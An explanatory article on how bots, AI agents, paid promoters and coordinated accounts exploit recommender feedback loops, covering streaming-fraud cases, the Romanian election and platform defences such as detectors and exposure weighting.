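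It is also unclear how the playlist result would scale, because Baumann and Mendler-Dünner varied the size of the group but not the size of the dataset. On a service with a billion playlists, 0.025% is 250,000 playlists, more than most fan clubs could organise. But a larger catalogue also has more songs with hardly any data, so the number of playlists needed might grow more slowly than the service does.

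### Influence on people who never meet the bot

A bot can affect people who never come across its account. Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, simulated a network of 100 accounts with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Most started near the middle, but a single bot always held an opinion of 0.8. A simple recommender learned from past engagement which opinions to show each user. Users who engaged with an opinion adjusted their own in response. The researchers ran each simulation with and without the bot, from the same random starting point, and repeated this 100 times.

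On average, only about two users engaged directly with the bot at each step, but its presence shifted the opinions of virtually all users by 11 to 15 percentage points. In both versions, the recommender model learned that people engage less with opinions far from their own. This learned effect was about 16% weaker with the bot present, because the bot's behaviour had become part of the model's general estimate of how users behave.

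*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on people and bots, describes how bots with little direct influence can still have a large collective effect because small changes spread through a network. It adds that bots are not necessarily more effective at this than people.

The simulation is weaker evidence about recommenders than the paper's title suggests. Direct contact with the bot was rare at any one step, but two contacts per step add up to about 180 over the 90 steps in which the recommender was active, an average of almost two per user. Users could also pass the bot's influence on to one another. Every version had a recommender, so the results don't show how much of the shift came through it and how much would have happened with random feeds.

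When the researchers removed the bot after 40 steps, its effect on everyone's opinions was still present at step 100, but was much smaller than if the bot had stayed. In the urn, most of an early advantage survives deletion. The difference is plausible because an urn keeps every ball forever, while the simulated users kept changing their minds. A music service probably falls in between, depending on how long old plays influence its model.

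The simulated users also engaged more with extreme views, which has no obvious counterpart in music. But in music recommendation, too, a model trained on everyone's data can pass the effect of one account's behaviour on to users with no connection to it.

### AI agents as a source of engagement

Bots now account for most web traffic. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had passed 50% more than a year before the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, had expected. But most of these visits have nothing to do with recommenders. Crawlers that collect AI training data, for example, may copy a page about a song without playing it. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, AI training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026 from crawlers whose purpose the company could identify.

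The closest available figures on personal agents come from HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly report by a company that sells tools for detecting and controlling such traffic. In August 2026, product and search pages made up 80% of agents' activity on its customers' sites, and content engagement made up 2.2%. Streaming and gaming sites together received 0.3% of agent traffic. These figures change quickly. In July, content engagement was 4% and streaming and gaming sites received 0.14%.

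These percentages describe how agents divide their visits, not how much of any site's engagement comes from agents. If streaming sites get 0.3% of agent visits, agents could account for a negligible or a noticeable fraction of plays, depending on how many people use the same sites. The categories also refer only to pages, so a visit to a streaming site might be a play, a search or a change of payment card.

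Nobody appears to have published the share of plays, likes or saves in a recommender's training data that comes from AI agents. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) calls for datasets of real recommendations that involve agents, but says simulation may be the only source at first. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) points out that the usual measures of a recommender's success, such as click-through rate, mostly measure human engagement. If agents click too, a rise in clicks may not mean that people are happier with their recommendations.

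*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot tell from an agent's action whether the agent chose it or its owner ordered it, because the owner could have written a private instruction that produces exactly the same action. A very fast reaction to unexpected news can suggest that no human was involved, but a slow one does not show whether a human was. Even a music service that could identify agents perfectly would therefore be unable to tell from a play alone whether it reflected the user's taste, the agent's own method of searching or an instruction to promote the song.

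Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the consequences on Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026 where all the users are AI agents. They sorted nearly 47,000 agents by signs of credibility, such as a verified email address and a good reputation score, and trained a model to predict up-votes. When half of the training data came from the least credible 40% of agents instead of the most credible 40%, the model's AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

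In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested nine recommenders on ten weeks of Moltbook data. Each recommender predicted which new forums an agent would post or comment in during the final week. The best method relied on which forums tend to share users. BPR, which tries to learn each user's preferences, did worse than a list of the most popular forums, and descriptions of the agents' personalities did not help.

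If agents behave like this on music services, their plays would give a recommender more information about what is already popular than about any listener's taste, which could increase popularity bias without anyone intending it. But the active agents on Moltbook had used only about two forums each, and even a person's taste would be hard to infer from so little data. The agents were also not choosing anything on behalf of a human audience.

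Bots and fans coordinate because somebody organises them, but personal agents could produce similar traffic without an organiser. Neither study tests this possibility. Millions of personal agents might run on a handful of AI models. If one of those models tends to pick the same few songs for a dinner party, the plays would come from millions of unconnected accounts with real owners, and could affect play counts much as a large campaign would.

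## Recorded cases of automated or staged popularity

Unlike a simulation, a song's release or an election can't be rerun without the false traffic. To show that false traffic made something popular, an investigator has to establish that the early traffic was automated or staged, that a recommender then showed the item to real people, and that this brought in a substantial part of the later audience. In the best-known cases, the evidence is often good on the first point, patchy on the second and almost absent on the third.

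### Billions of plays without a hit

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, in the US Department of Justice's first criminal case over streaming fraud that used AI-generated music. A federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the department's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum sentence was five years, and Smith agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, writes Cooke (2026) in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*.

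*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, sets out the method. Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open accounts with them on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, usually on family plans because those cost less per user. He paid for the accounts with debit cards in the names of invented employees. Cloud computers ran many accounts at once in browser tabs, small programs kept his songs playing, and private network connections hid that everything ran from one house.

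In an October 2017 email, Smith calculated the income from 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each. Each of the 1,040 bots could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each bot would bring in around $95 a month, far more than its subscription cost.

At times Smith had as many as 10,000 active accounts. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million bot plays in one month of 2023, about four times the 2017 rate. In February 2024 Smith boasted of over 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. The indictment put the fraud at more than $10 million, but the figure associated with his conviction is over $8 million.

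Smith avoided having a hit because streaming services look for sudden jumps in plays of individual songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote to a partner in May 2019. Smith's own catalogue was too small to hide millions of plays. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied thousands more songs, which Smith gave random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited to artists with names like Calm Knuckles. A billion plays spread over 50,000 songs is 20,000 each, far more than the couple per song that prosecutors described, but over five years each song would get only about eleven a day, which is still easy to overlook.

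Spreading the plays cost Smith nothing, because of the way services pay. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use a pro rata system, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. The service sets aside a pool of money and divides it by share of plays:

payment = pool × (plays of the owner's songs / all plays)

Suppose the pool is $1 million, real listeners play 200 million songs, and bots add another 10 million plays. The bots' owner receives 10/210 of the pool, or $47,619, and everyone else shares that much less.

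| How the owner spreads 10 million bot plays | Payment | Plays per song |
|---|---|---|
| All on one song | $47,619 | 10,000,000 |
| Evenly over 10,000 songs | $47,619 | 1,000 |

The payment is the same in both rows, but a ranker that sorts by plays would treat the songs very differently. In the first row, one song has almost 5% of all plays on the service and would top any chart. In the second, hardly anyone will ever see any of the 10,000 songs. Someone committing royalty fraud therefore has good reason to avoid runaway popularity.

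Nothing in the indictment suggests that recommenders carried Smith's songs to real listeners. The scheme did not need real listeners and was poorly designed to reach them. Accounts that play only one person's songs mostly lead a recommender to group those songs together, so it would most likely have recommended them to Smith's other bots. The loop gain was probably close to zero. Prosecutors did not need to measure it, and only the streaming services could count how many people heard the songs.

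In March 2018, a distributor, one of the firms that deliver music to streaming services, warned Smith about a suspicious song. That October, after several services complained, it planned to remove all of his releases. In March 2019, a streaming service told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud. Smith denied everything each time, and the scheme ran for about five more years.

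### Estimates of the scale of fraud

Smith needed a business partner to get songs in bulk, but now anyone can generate them. Deezer, the French streaming service whose playlist model the earlier fan experiment used, publishes the most detailed figures on the effects. It has run its own detector of AI-generated music since January 2025. The table combines figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (July 2026) with the update in Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026).

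| Measure | Deezer's figure |
|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated tracks uploaded per day | Nearly 90,000 |
| Their share of all uploads | Over 50% on peak days |
| Their share of all streams | 1–3% |
| Share of those streams judged fraudulent, 2025 | Up to 85% |
| Share of streams across the whole catalogue judged fraudulent, 2025 | 8% |

The table suggests that most of the fraudulent streams Deezer catches go to music that isn't fully AI-generated, although people often quote the 85% as though AI music were the main vehicle for fraud. Fully AI-generated tracks receive 1–3% of streams. If 85% of those are fraudulent, they make up between 0.9% and 2.6% of everything played on Deezer. Fraud as a whole is 8% of streams, so fully AI-generated tracks account for at most about a third of it. The calculation is rough because the share of streams is a 2026 figure and the two fraud rates are from 2025.

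Deezer attributes the low share of listening to its policy of keeping detected tracks out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. It had excluded 42 million tracks by August 2026. This policy deliberately cuts the feedback loop for this kind of music, so the figures can't show how widely a recommender would otherwise have spread it.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists from other services. Of the streaming users surveyed, 74% thought they had none. However, one track in a library of hundreds is enough to count, and people who switch services may not be typical. Deezer also does not know how the tracks got there. A recommender or a friend may have suggested them.

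Estimates of fraud across the industry vary widely. Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection to music businesses, has put it at at least 10% of streams. The Centre national de la musique, a French public body, studied data from Spotify, Deezer and Qobuz and found that 1–3% of French streams in 2021 were false, but described this as a minimum because it covered only what the services had detected. Deezer's 8% falls in between, and Deezer also sells detection technology, though only for AI-generated music.

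These numbers may differ because fraud varies between countries and years, or because the companies define it differently. If a fan plays one song on repeat overnight, those plays might count as fraud in one total but not in another. The totals also depend on how well each service detects fraud. A service that improves its detector can report more fraud even if there is less of it, and fraudulent plays that no detector catches can only be guessed at. Fraud probably accounts for at least a few percent of streams, but the evidence is too uncertain for a precise worldwide figure.

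These figures often appear beside a larger one. Deezer cites a study in which CISAC, a federation of authors' societies, warned that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. That figure is a forecast of AI's effect on creators' income, not a measure of how many plays are fake.

### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown case is nearly the reverse of the Smith case, because the AI-generated act reached a large human audience and nobody has shown that its early plays were fake.

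The Velvet Sundown, a supposed four-piece rock band, released two albums on Spotify in June 2025. GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports that within weeks its songs were in Discover Weekly, the playlist Spotify's software generates for each user, and on other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. According to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*, Reddit users became suspicious when they found the songs in their own Discover Weekly and could learn nothing about the band. A person who claimed to speak for the band then told journalists about its use of AI, but later admitted having no connection with the band. The band's official accounts eventually described it as a synthetic music project.

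The band had about 300,000 monthly listeners when the Reddit posts appeared, according to the music writer Chris Dalla Riva in *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, published in Can't Get Much Higher. BGR's *An AI-Generated Rock Band Topped 500,000 Listeners On Spotify* put the figure at over 550,000 about a week later, and Berklee gives a later figure of more than 1.4 million. A monthly listener is anyone who has played a song at least once in the past 28 days, so the number does not measure how many people liked the music. Most of the growth came after the exposure, when journalists were writing about the band every day and many people must have looked it up out of curiosity.

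The first 300,000 came before the news coverage. Louder traced part of the traffic to two playlists by the same user, which placed the band's songs between tracks by the Beatles, Taylor Swift, the Rolling Stones and other stars. Listeners who wanted 1970s nostalgia would have come across the band without looking for it and let it play.

Someone who wanted to influence a recommender that learns from playlists would also choose this arrangement. The playlists may therefore have both brought in plays directly and influenced where the software recommended the songs next, which would explain the songs' appearances in Discover Weekly quite well. But this is a reconstruction, and the playlists' owner may simply have liked the songs. The public record doesn't show whether the playlists or the recommendations came first, who asked for the songs to be added to the playlists, or whether anyone paid.

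MusicRadar's *There's not a shred of evidence on the internet* describes other AI-generated artists with no apparent fans who gained hundreds of thousands of streams by being placed on popular playlists.

Spotify gives artists a breakdown of where their streams come from, including its own algorithmic playlists and playlists made by listeners. Whoever runs The Velvet Sundown's account could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing that breakdown for June 2025. It would show which plays came through a recommendation, but not how many of those recommendations resulted from the two playlists.

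### Staged fans and the band Geese

Marketing firms can also use people to stage popularity. In March 2026, the founders of Chaotic Good Projects, an American agency, explained on a podcast by the trade magazine Billboard how they promote songs on TikTok. They run many accounts that look like those of ordinary users, and one founder said their office is "overrun with iPhones". They use the accounts to post enough videos with a client's song to "simulate the idea that the song is trending", as quoted in Gizmodo's *This Is What a Music Industry ‘Plant’ Looks Like in 2026* (2026).

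The agency also sells what it calls a narrative campaign, in which its accounts praise a client's talent in the comments under posts about that client (Levin, 2026, *Chaotic Good, Explained*). The founders reasoned that many people take their opinion of an album from the first comment they see. The experiment with planted up-votes by Muchnik and colleagues gives that idea some support.

Reports disagree on whether any of the agency's traffic is automated. DW's *Fake TikTok fans and pop music's 'unethical' marketing* (2026) describes an automated system, but the founders told Billboard that employees and contractors run the accounts. The student newspaper Daily Trojan reports that the agency denies using bots or AI to generate engagement. By the founders' own account, the traffic was coordinated and deceptive but produced by people.

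Most of the anger fell on one client, the Brooklyn rock band Geese, whose fourth album had made them suddenly famous in late 2025. In April, WIRED published an article whose headline called the excitement around the band a "psyop" (psychological operation). Another founder of the agency had confirmed to the magazine that it ran a TikTok campaign for Geese, but the campaign's size and content are less clear.

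Geese's singer, Cameron Winter, told Rolling Stone that the news had alarmed the band and that they had demanded an explanation from their label. According to Winter, quoted in Stereogum, the label answered that there had been no comments, fake fans or bots, only "low-effort TikTok posts". Graves (2026) reports in *Geese on Psyop Claims* that the bassist, Dominic DiGesu, invited sceptics to come to a concert and count the bots. In MusicRadar's *People are rejecting the algorithm*, Tim Putnam of Partisan Records, the band's label, said that the rise had not looked fast from the inside, and his colleague Zena White said that people were "rejecting the algorithm".

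DiGesu's reply is a good answer to the charge that the fans are fake, since all but six of the 28 dates on the band's tour had sold out by late July, according to Levin. But it doesn't address the possibility that staged posts led TikTok to show the band to people who then became real fans. A successful campaign of this kind would also lead to sold-out shows.

There are good reasons to doubt that the agency's campaign for Geese worked. Garbage Day's *The Geese Psyop Is A Psyop* objects that WIRED took the agency's sales pitch at face value and published no accounts or viewing figures to support it. Three TikTok accounts that an analyst linked to the agency had unimpressive reach. The largest had about 64,000 followers and a couple of big hits, but some of its videos had only a few hundred views. Geese also had a conventional history of good press, with coverage in Rolling Stone and The New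 York Times as early as 2021. Garbage Day's chart tracking suggests that success usually spreads from streaming services to social media and rarely the other way.

Levin, who writes for the music data company Chartmetric, looked for traces of the campaign in public data and found little. The band's TikTok posts did not have far more comments than those of similar artists. Its most popular song had just over 30 million streams, whereas Dominic Fike's "Babydoll", which really was going viral, gained about a billion in a year. Strong ticket sales with modest streaming suggest a fairly small and devoted audience, not what one would expect from a campaign aimed at casual viewers.

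The campaign could still have helped. The agency's posts remain on TikTok indefinitely, outsiders don't know when the campaign began, and the client list doesn't include what a label spent, which could have been $50 or far more. A few hundred views could matter to a band when R is close to 1, but would be too few to notice in the totals a year later. Kristin Robinson, who hosted the Billboard podcast, told Levin that such campaigns "usually don't work" and that the song has to be very good. Salganik and Watts also found limits to what false popularity could do in the Music Lab.

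On the evidence, the campaign for Geese was real, its effect is unknown, and a large effect seems unlikely.

*The Geese Psyop Is A Psyop* acknowledges one successful case, that of the online personality Andrew Tate in 2022. Members of Tate's paid fan club could earn benefits by flooding TikTok with clips of him, which apparently led the recommender to treat his name as a trend. The campaign took thousands of clips from committed followers, a scale few record labels could match.

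### Paid posts and older methods

Labels also pay people with an existing audience to promote songs. In NPR's *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs* (2026), five TikTok creators described the process. A label or agency asks for a price, approves a draft of the video and pays once it is online. Two creators quoted rates between $150 and $600 per video. Creators often don't tell viewers about the payment. One with 1.1 million followers said labels and agencies often ask them not to, because everyone assumes a disclosed advertisement will do worse.

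If viewers are more likely to watch and share a post they believe to be sincere, the label is paying partly for secrecy, because the recommender learns from those responses. All the creators said they accept only songs they would probably have promoted anyway. Some labels have moved to a scheme where anyone can submit clips and earn, for example, $2 per thousand views, which pays people directly for making clips that the recommender promotes.

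The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tells influencers to disclose any financial relationship with a brand, but would not tell NPR whether undisclosed song promotions break its rules. NPR also asked many record labels about the practice, but neither they nor Chaotic Good had replied by publication.

People in the music business exploited feedback loops long before recommenders existed. DW recounts that in the 1970s the record company Casablanca bribed the Billboard editor responsible for the charts. Big department stores stocked only records that were on the charts, so a false chart position put a record in front of customers who made genuine purchases. DW also describes a hacker who claimed in 2019 to have taken over between 150,000 and 250,000 German Spotify accounts and made them play rap songs nonstop. The label named in the documentary denied the allegations.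 If the claim is true, this method had an advantage over Smith's because the stolen accounts had real listening histories, so a personalised recommender might have suggested the songs to real people with similar tastes.

### Romania's presidential election

The most consequential recorded case is Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and had campaigned largely on TikTok. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence and interior ministry notes about the campaign. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

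The notes contain most of what the authorities have made public about the traffic. The domestic intelligence service, SRI, reported that a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done very little until 11 November. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 within a month to people who promoted Georgescu. The interior ministry described a parallel campaign in which influencers took money to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, while commenters named Georgescu.

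This is strong evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of who was behind it. The notes compared the methods to Russian operations but gave the public little proof of a link. Later that December, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The party denied meaning to help Georgescu. If Snoop's report and the party's denial are both accurate, some of the coordinated traffic came from people who wanted another candidate to win.

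TikTok first reported removing a network of 78 accounts that supported Georgescu and had fewer than 2,000 followers in total. In December it announced that it had removed a cluster of more than 27,000 accounts, which it connected to a seller of fake engagement. The authorities had also complained that Georgescu's videos lacked the labels required for election material and so reached more people than other candidates' videos. TikTok denied treating his account differently.

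TikTok has not published how many For You feeds showed Georgescu's videos because of the coordinated accounts, so outsiders have had to use test accounts instead. Before the repeat election in May 2025, the campaign group Global Witness set up new accounts that showed equal interest in both leading candidates. Their feeds contained nearly three times as much far-right content as all other political content. TikTok called the test unscientific. Even if the results are accurate, they cover only a few new accounts in 2025 and can't separate the effect of coordinated traffic from that of ordinary users, who may have watched far-right videos for longer.

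The effect on votes is even harder to measure. About 2.1 million people voted for Georgescu, and some of them would have done so without TikTok. The court based its decision on hidden campaign funding and unequal treatment of the candidates online, and did not estimate how many votes had changed. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and noted that violations committed through social media are difficult to prove.

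TikTok could use its logs to estimate how many of Georgescu's exposures depended on the accounts it deleted. Its engineers could remove those accounts' engagement, run the ranking again and count how many exposures disappear. The estimate would be reasonable for the first round of recommendations but less reliable for later rounds. By then millions of real people had watched and shared the videos, and the engineers would have to guess what those people would have done if the videos had never reached them.

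## Automatic defences and their limits

A streaming service can look for suspect plays and stop counting them, or it can make every song's exposure depend less on its past plays. Discounting suspect plays requires an accurate and quick detector. Weakening the feedback loop needs no detector, but it also slows the rise of songs that listeners found for themselves.

### How Spotify treats artificial streams

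According to *Artificial Streaming*, a Spotify guide for musicians, the company pays no royalties for artificial streams it detects and leaves them out of charts and public play counts. These streams also "do not positively influence recommendation algorithms". In more serious cases, Spotify may drop the song from its playlists, or remove it altogether if it seems to exist mainly to collect artificial streams.

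Spotify also puts pressure on distributors. It sends them monthly reports of confirmed cases, according to its *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*, and fines them €10 per track per month, according to the distributor FUGA. DigDis' *Artificial streaming on Spotify* says that Spotify classes a track as artificial when it judges more than 90% of the track's streams in a month to be artificial. The same threshold probably triggers the fine.

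A fine per track makes it expensive to spread bot plays thinly across many songs, as Michael Smith did. In the earlier royalty example, 10 million bot plays earned $47,619 whether they went to one song or to 10,000. If Spotify caught all the plays, the fine would be €10 for one song and €100,000 for 10,000.

But the fine would rarely affect a campaign that starts a feedback loop. If 1,000 automated plays lead to 4,000 human ones, as in the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.8, only 20% of the song's plays are artificial. Spotify's other penalties would still apply to the 1,000 automated plays if it detects them.

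The guide also tells musicians that sellers who promise better placement in algorithmic recommendations are lying. This is good advice, since many such sellers are swindlers, but the claim is reliable only when Spotify detects the bot plays. A recommender has no basis for treating an undetected bot play differently from any other. The policy on artificial streams also doesn't cover fans who add a song to 250 playlists, because they can do so without playing it.

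It can be hard to know whom to punish. The Source, another distributor, passes the fine on to the rights holder but acknowledges that the label is not always responsible. A fan or a dishonest promoter may have bought the plays without the band's knowledge. Spotify's word "positively" leaves open whether detected plays can count against a song. If they can, someone could harm a rival by buying obviously fake plays for the rival's song, so ignoring detected plays would be safer.

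### Removing tracks and not recommending them

Spotify also filters the music itself. In September 2025 it announced a system to identify uploaders and tracks that use spam tactics, such as mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and to stop recommending them. It planned to introduce the system cautiously to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders. By 20 October 2026 Spotify had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Many of those tracks may still be on the service, where people can search for them.

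News reports often add that Spotify has removed 75 million tracks. Spotify announced that figure on 25 September 2025, and it covers the year ending that month (eWeek, *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*, 2025). TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) presented it as news in July 2026, as did the headline of Paul's *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (2026) in October. Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026) dated the removals to "earlier this year". Spotify itself cited "more than 75 million" again in October 2026 without giving a period, most likely referring to the same tracks.

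A Spotify executive quoted by Tubefilter (2026) said that the company completely removes only "egregious spam". To find tracks to exclude, it combines listeners' behaviour, upload patterns, track information and outside tools that detect AI-generated music, because "no single signal catches slop or spam on its own". Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) includes that statement and a warning that AI detection will become harder. Spotify also looks for "spammy playlist networks". This search might catch one person who controls 250 accounts, but it could also catch a fan club.

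Paul reports that Spotify studied the tracks that listeners skipped, ignored or asked not to hear, and found that these tracks were consistently spam. Skips are useful evidence because a promoter's bots can add plays but can't stop real listeners from skipping. However, the service gets this evidence only after it has played the track to real people.

Excluding a track from Spotify's recommendations reduces its loop gain to zero, however many bots play it. But exclusion would barely have reduced Smith's royalties, because his own bots supplied the plays. To stop royalty fraud, a service has to discount the bot plays. The spam filter is also unlikely to catch a good song by a real band whose label bought the first few thousand plays, since neither the song nor the uploader looks like spam.

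Since September 2026, Spotify has also put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that appear to present an AI-generated person as an artist. It leaves these profiles out of recommendations by default, with exceptions such as for listeners who follow them. The Velvet Sundown would probably get the badge. Because the badge depends on the artist's identity and not on whether its plays are genuine, the rule would then have kept the band out of Discover Weekly even if all its early listeners were real.

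The number of excluded tracks is a poor measure of how much people's listening has changed. Excluding a single popular song could affect millions of listeners, more than excluding 50 million songs that nobody was hearing.

### Why many flags are wrong

Suppose 1% of 10 million plays are automated, and a detector catches 90% of automated plays but also wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 90,000 of the 100,000 automated plays and 99,000 of the 9.9 million human ones. Only about 48% of the flagged plays are automated, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all plays correctly.

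In general,

share of flags that are correct = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of plays that are automated, t is the share of automated plays that the detector catches, and f is the share of human plays that it wrongly flags. The table keeps t at 90% and changes the other two.

| Automated share of plays | Human plays wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
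|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 8% | 1% | 720,000 | 92,000 | 89% |

When 8% of streams are fraudulent, which is Deezer's figure for 2025, most of the same detector's flags are correct. A much smaller share would be correct in a part of the catalogue where fraud is rare.

A second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the service acts only when two such detectors both flag a play, it catches 81,000 automated plays and wrongly flags 990 human ones, so 99% of its flags are correct. However, it misses 19% of the automated plays instead of 10%.

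Counting the flags on each song also helps. A song with 1,000 human plays would collect about 10 flags, all of them wrong, while one with 900 human plays and 100 automated ones would collect about 99, so the two are easy to tell apart.

Both improvements assume that mistakes are scattered at random, which is probably false. Someone who falls asleep to the same track every night may resemble a bot on every test and trigger dozens of flags on one song. If the song has only 50 plays, that one listener could make most of them look fake.

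The accuracy a service needs depends on what it does with flagged plays. If it only excludes them from the training data, the detector in the first example removes 1% of human plays, which does little harm when they are spread evenly across songs. Fining a distributor or deleting a song on the same evidence would be reckless. A service could also weight each play by the probability that it is human, which in the example is about 0.52 for a flagged play and 0.999 for an unflagged one.

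### What remains after a late deletion

Even a detector that correctly identifies every automated play can act too late. In the earlier urn example, two songs had 10 plays each before one got 10 automated plays. If the platform deletes those 10 once the songs have 1,000 plays between them, the promoted song's expected share falls only from 66.7% to 66.3%.

Listeners supplied the other 970 plays after the initial 20. Without the automated plays, each song would have received 485 of them on average. With the automated plays, the promoted song received about 647, so about 162 human plays moved from the other song to the promoted one. The table shows the averages after each further correction.

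| Correction | Promoted song | Other song | Promoted song's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 333 | 66.7% |
| Delete the 10 automated plays | 657 | 333 | 66.3% |
| Also discount the 162 plays they attracted | 495 | 333 | 59.8% |
| Also credit the other song with the 162 plays it lost | 495 | 495 | 50.0% |

The last correction restores the balance, but the service would have to credit a song with plays that never happened. It could use the adjusted counts inside the recommender, but it could hardly pay royalties on them. With real songs, it would also have to estimate the 162, and it couldn't tell which individual plays to discount.

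The loop-gain model also shows why detectors need to act early. With a loop gain of 0.8, 1,000 automated plays lead to 4,000 human ones. If a detector removes 900 of the 1,000 before they affect any recommendations, the total falls to 400. If a perfect detector removes all 1,000 after the first round, 800 human plays are already in the log and lead to another 3,200, so the total is still 4,000. Late deletion would help more on a real service, because old plays can influence many rounds of training.

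A service could wait a week before letting a new song's plays influence recommendations, which would give the detector time to work. But legitimate new releases would also get fewer plays. In the earlier example, a song's loop gain started at 1.6 and fell by a quarter every week, and a seed of 1,000 plays led to about 7,300 more. With a one-week delay, the loop gain would be down to 1.2 when the seed plays began to count, and they would lead to about 3,600 more.

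### Exploration

A common method of exploration, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, ranks items by

score = average response so far + √(2 × log f(t) / T)

where T is the number of times the system has shown the item, t is the number of rounds so far, and f(t) = 1 + t × (log t)². The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 5,000 rounds it is about 1.6 for an item shown 10 times and 0.16 for one shown 1,000 times. If a response is either a click (1) or no click (0), an item shown 10 times without a single click still outranks one that everybody clicked in 1,000 showings.

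*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) tested UCB and four other methods on a simulated user. The system chose five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Each time the system showed an item, the user's interest in it rose or fell slightly, depending on the item and on whether the user clicked. The researchers call the process degenerate if interest drifts without limit towards extreme liking or dislike.

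Every method except random selection soon settled on the same five items. Systems given the user's exact interests drove interest to extremes faster than those that learned by trial and error, and UCB was the slowest of the methods that responded to clicks. Adding a little noise to a system given the user's interests sped up the drift, because it led the system to recommend items that the user could become more attached to. Only larger amounts slowed the drift.

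Steadily adding new items to the catalogue helped more. UCB then kept interest from running to extremes, because it always tries an item it has never shown. The two systems with perfect knowledge still degenerated at every growth rate the researchers tried.

The study concerns one person's interests, not an item's popularity among many people, so it only indirectly supports exploration as a defence against runaway hits. The urn model suggests that modest exploration does little to correct an existing lead, since the shares evened out only slowly even when a fifth of plays ignored popularity.

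Exploration may be more valuable for the data it produces. A promoter can make bots play a song, but can't choose which accounts the service picks for a random trial. If 1% of accounts are bots that always finish the promoted song, and real listeners finish it 20% of the time, a random sample will finish it 20.8% of the time on average. With 100 trial exposures, the typical chance error is about four percentage points, so the bots' effect of 0.8 points would be too small to detect. This protection disappears if early engagement decides which items get a trial, and on X, likes help decide that.

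Exploration also makes recommendations worse, because most new songs will appeal to a random listener less than the recommender's usual choice would. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and giving each one 100 trial exposures would use up 9 million exposures daily. Exploration on that scale is practical only if a filter first removes most of the spam.

### Correcting for unequal exposure

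Inverse-propensity weighting changes how a recommender learns, so the service need not show different songs just to collect better data. The propensity p(u, i) is the probability that listener u's response to song i ends up in the log. The method divides each logged error by this probability:

corrected error = (1/N) × Σ δ( f(u, i), r(u, i) ) / p(u, i)

The sum covers the logged pairs, as in the training formula in the first section, but N is the number of all possible pairs of listener and song. A pair with a 1% chance of being in the log counts 100 times when it appears. On average, this cancels the unequal exposure, so the result matches the error over all pairs, including those missing from the log.

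Suppose a service has 1,000 listeners and two songs, each of which 20% of listeners would play if it were recommended to them. The service recommends one song, a hit, to 500 listeners chosen at random and the other, an obscure song, to 10. On average, the hit gets 100 plays and the obscure song gets 2. Each play of the hit has a weight of 2 and each play of the obscure song has a weight of 100, so both songs reach a weighted total of 200, the number of plays each would get if it were recommended to everyone.

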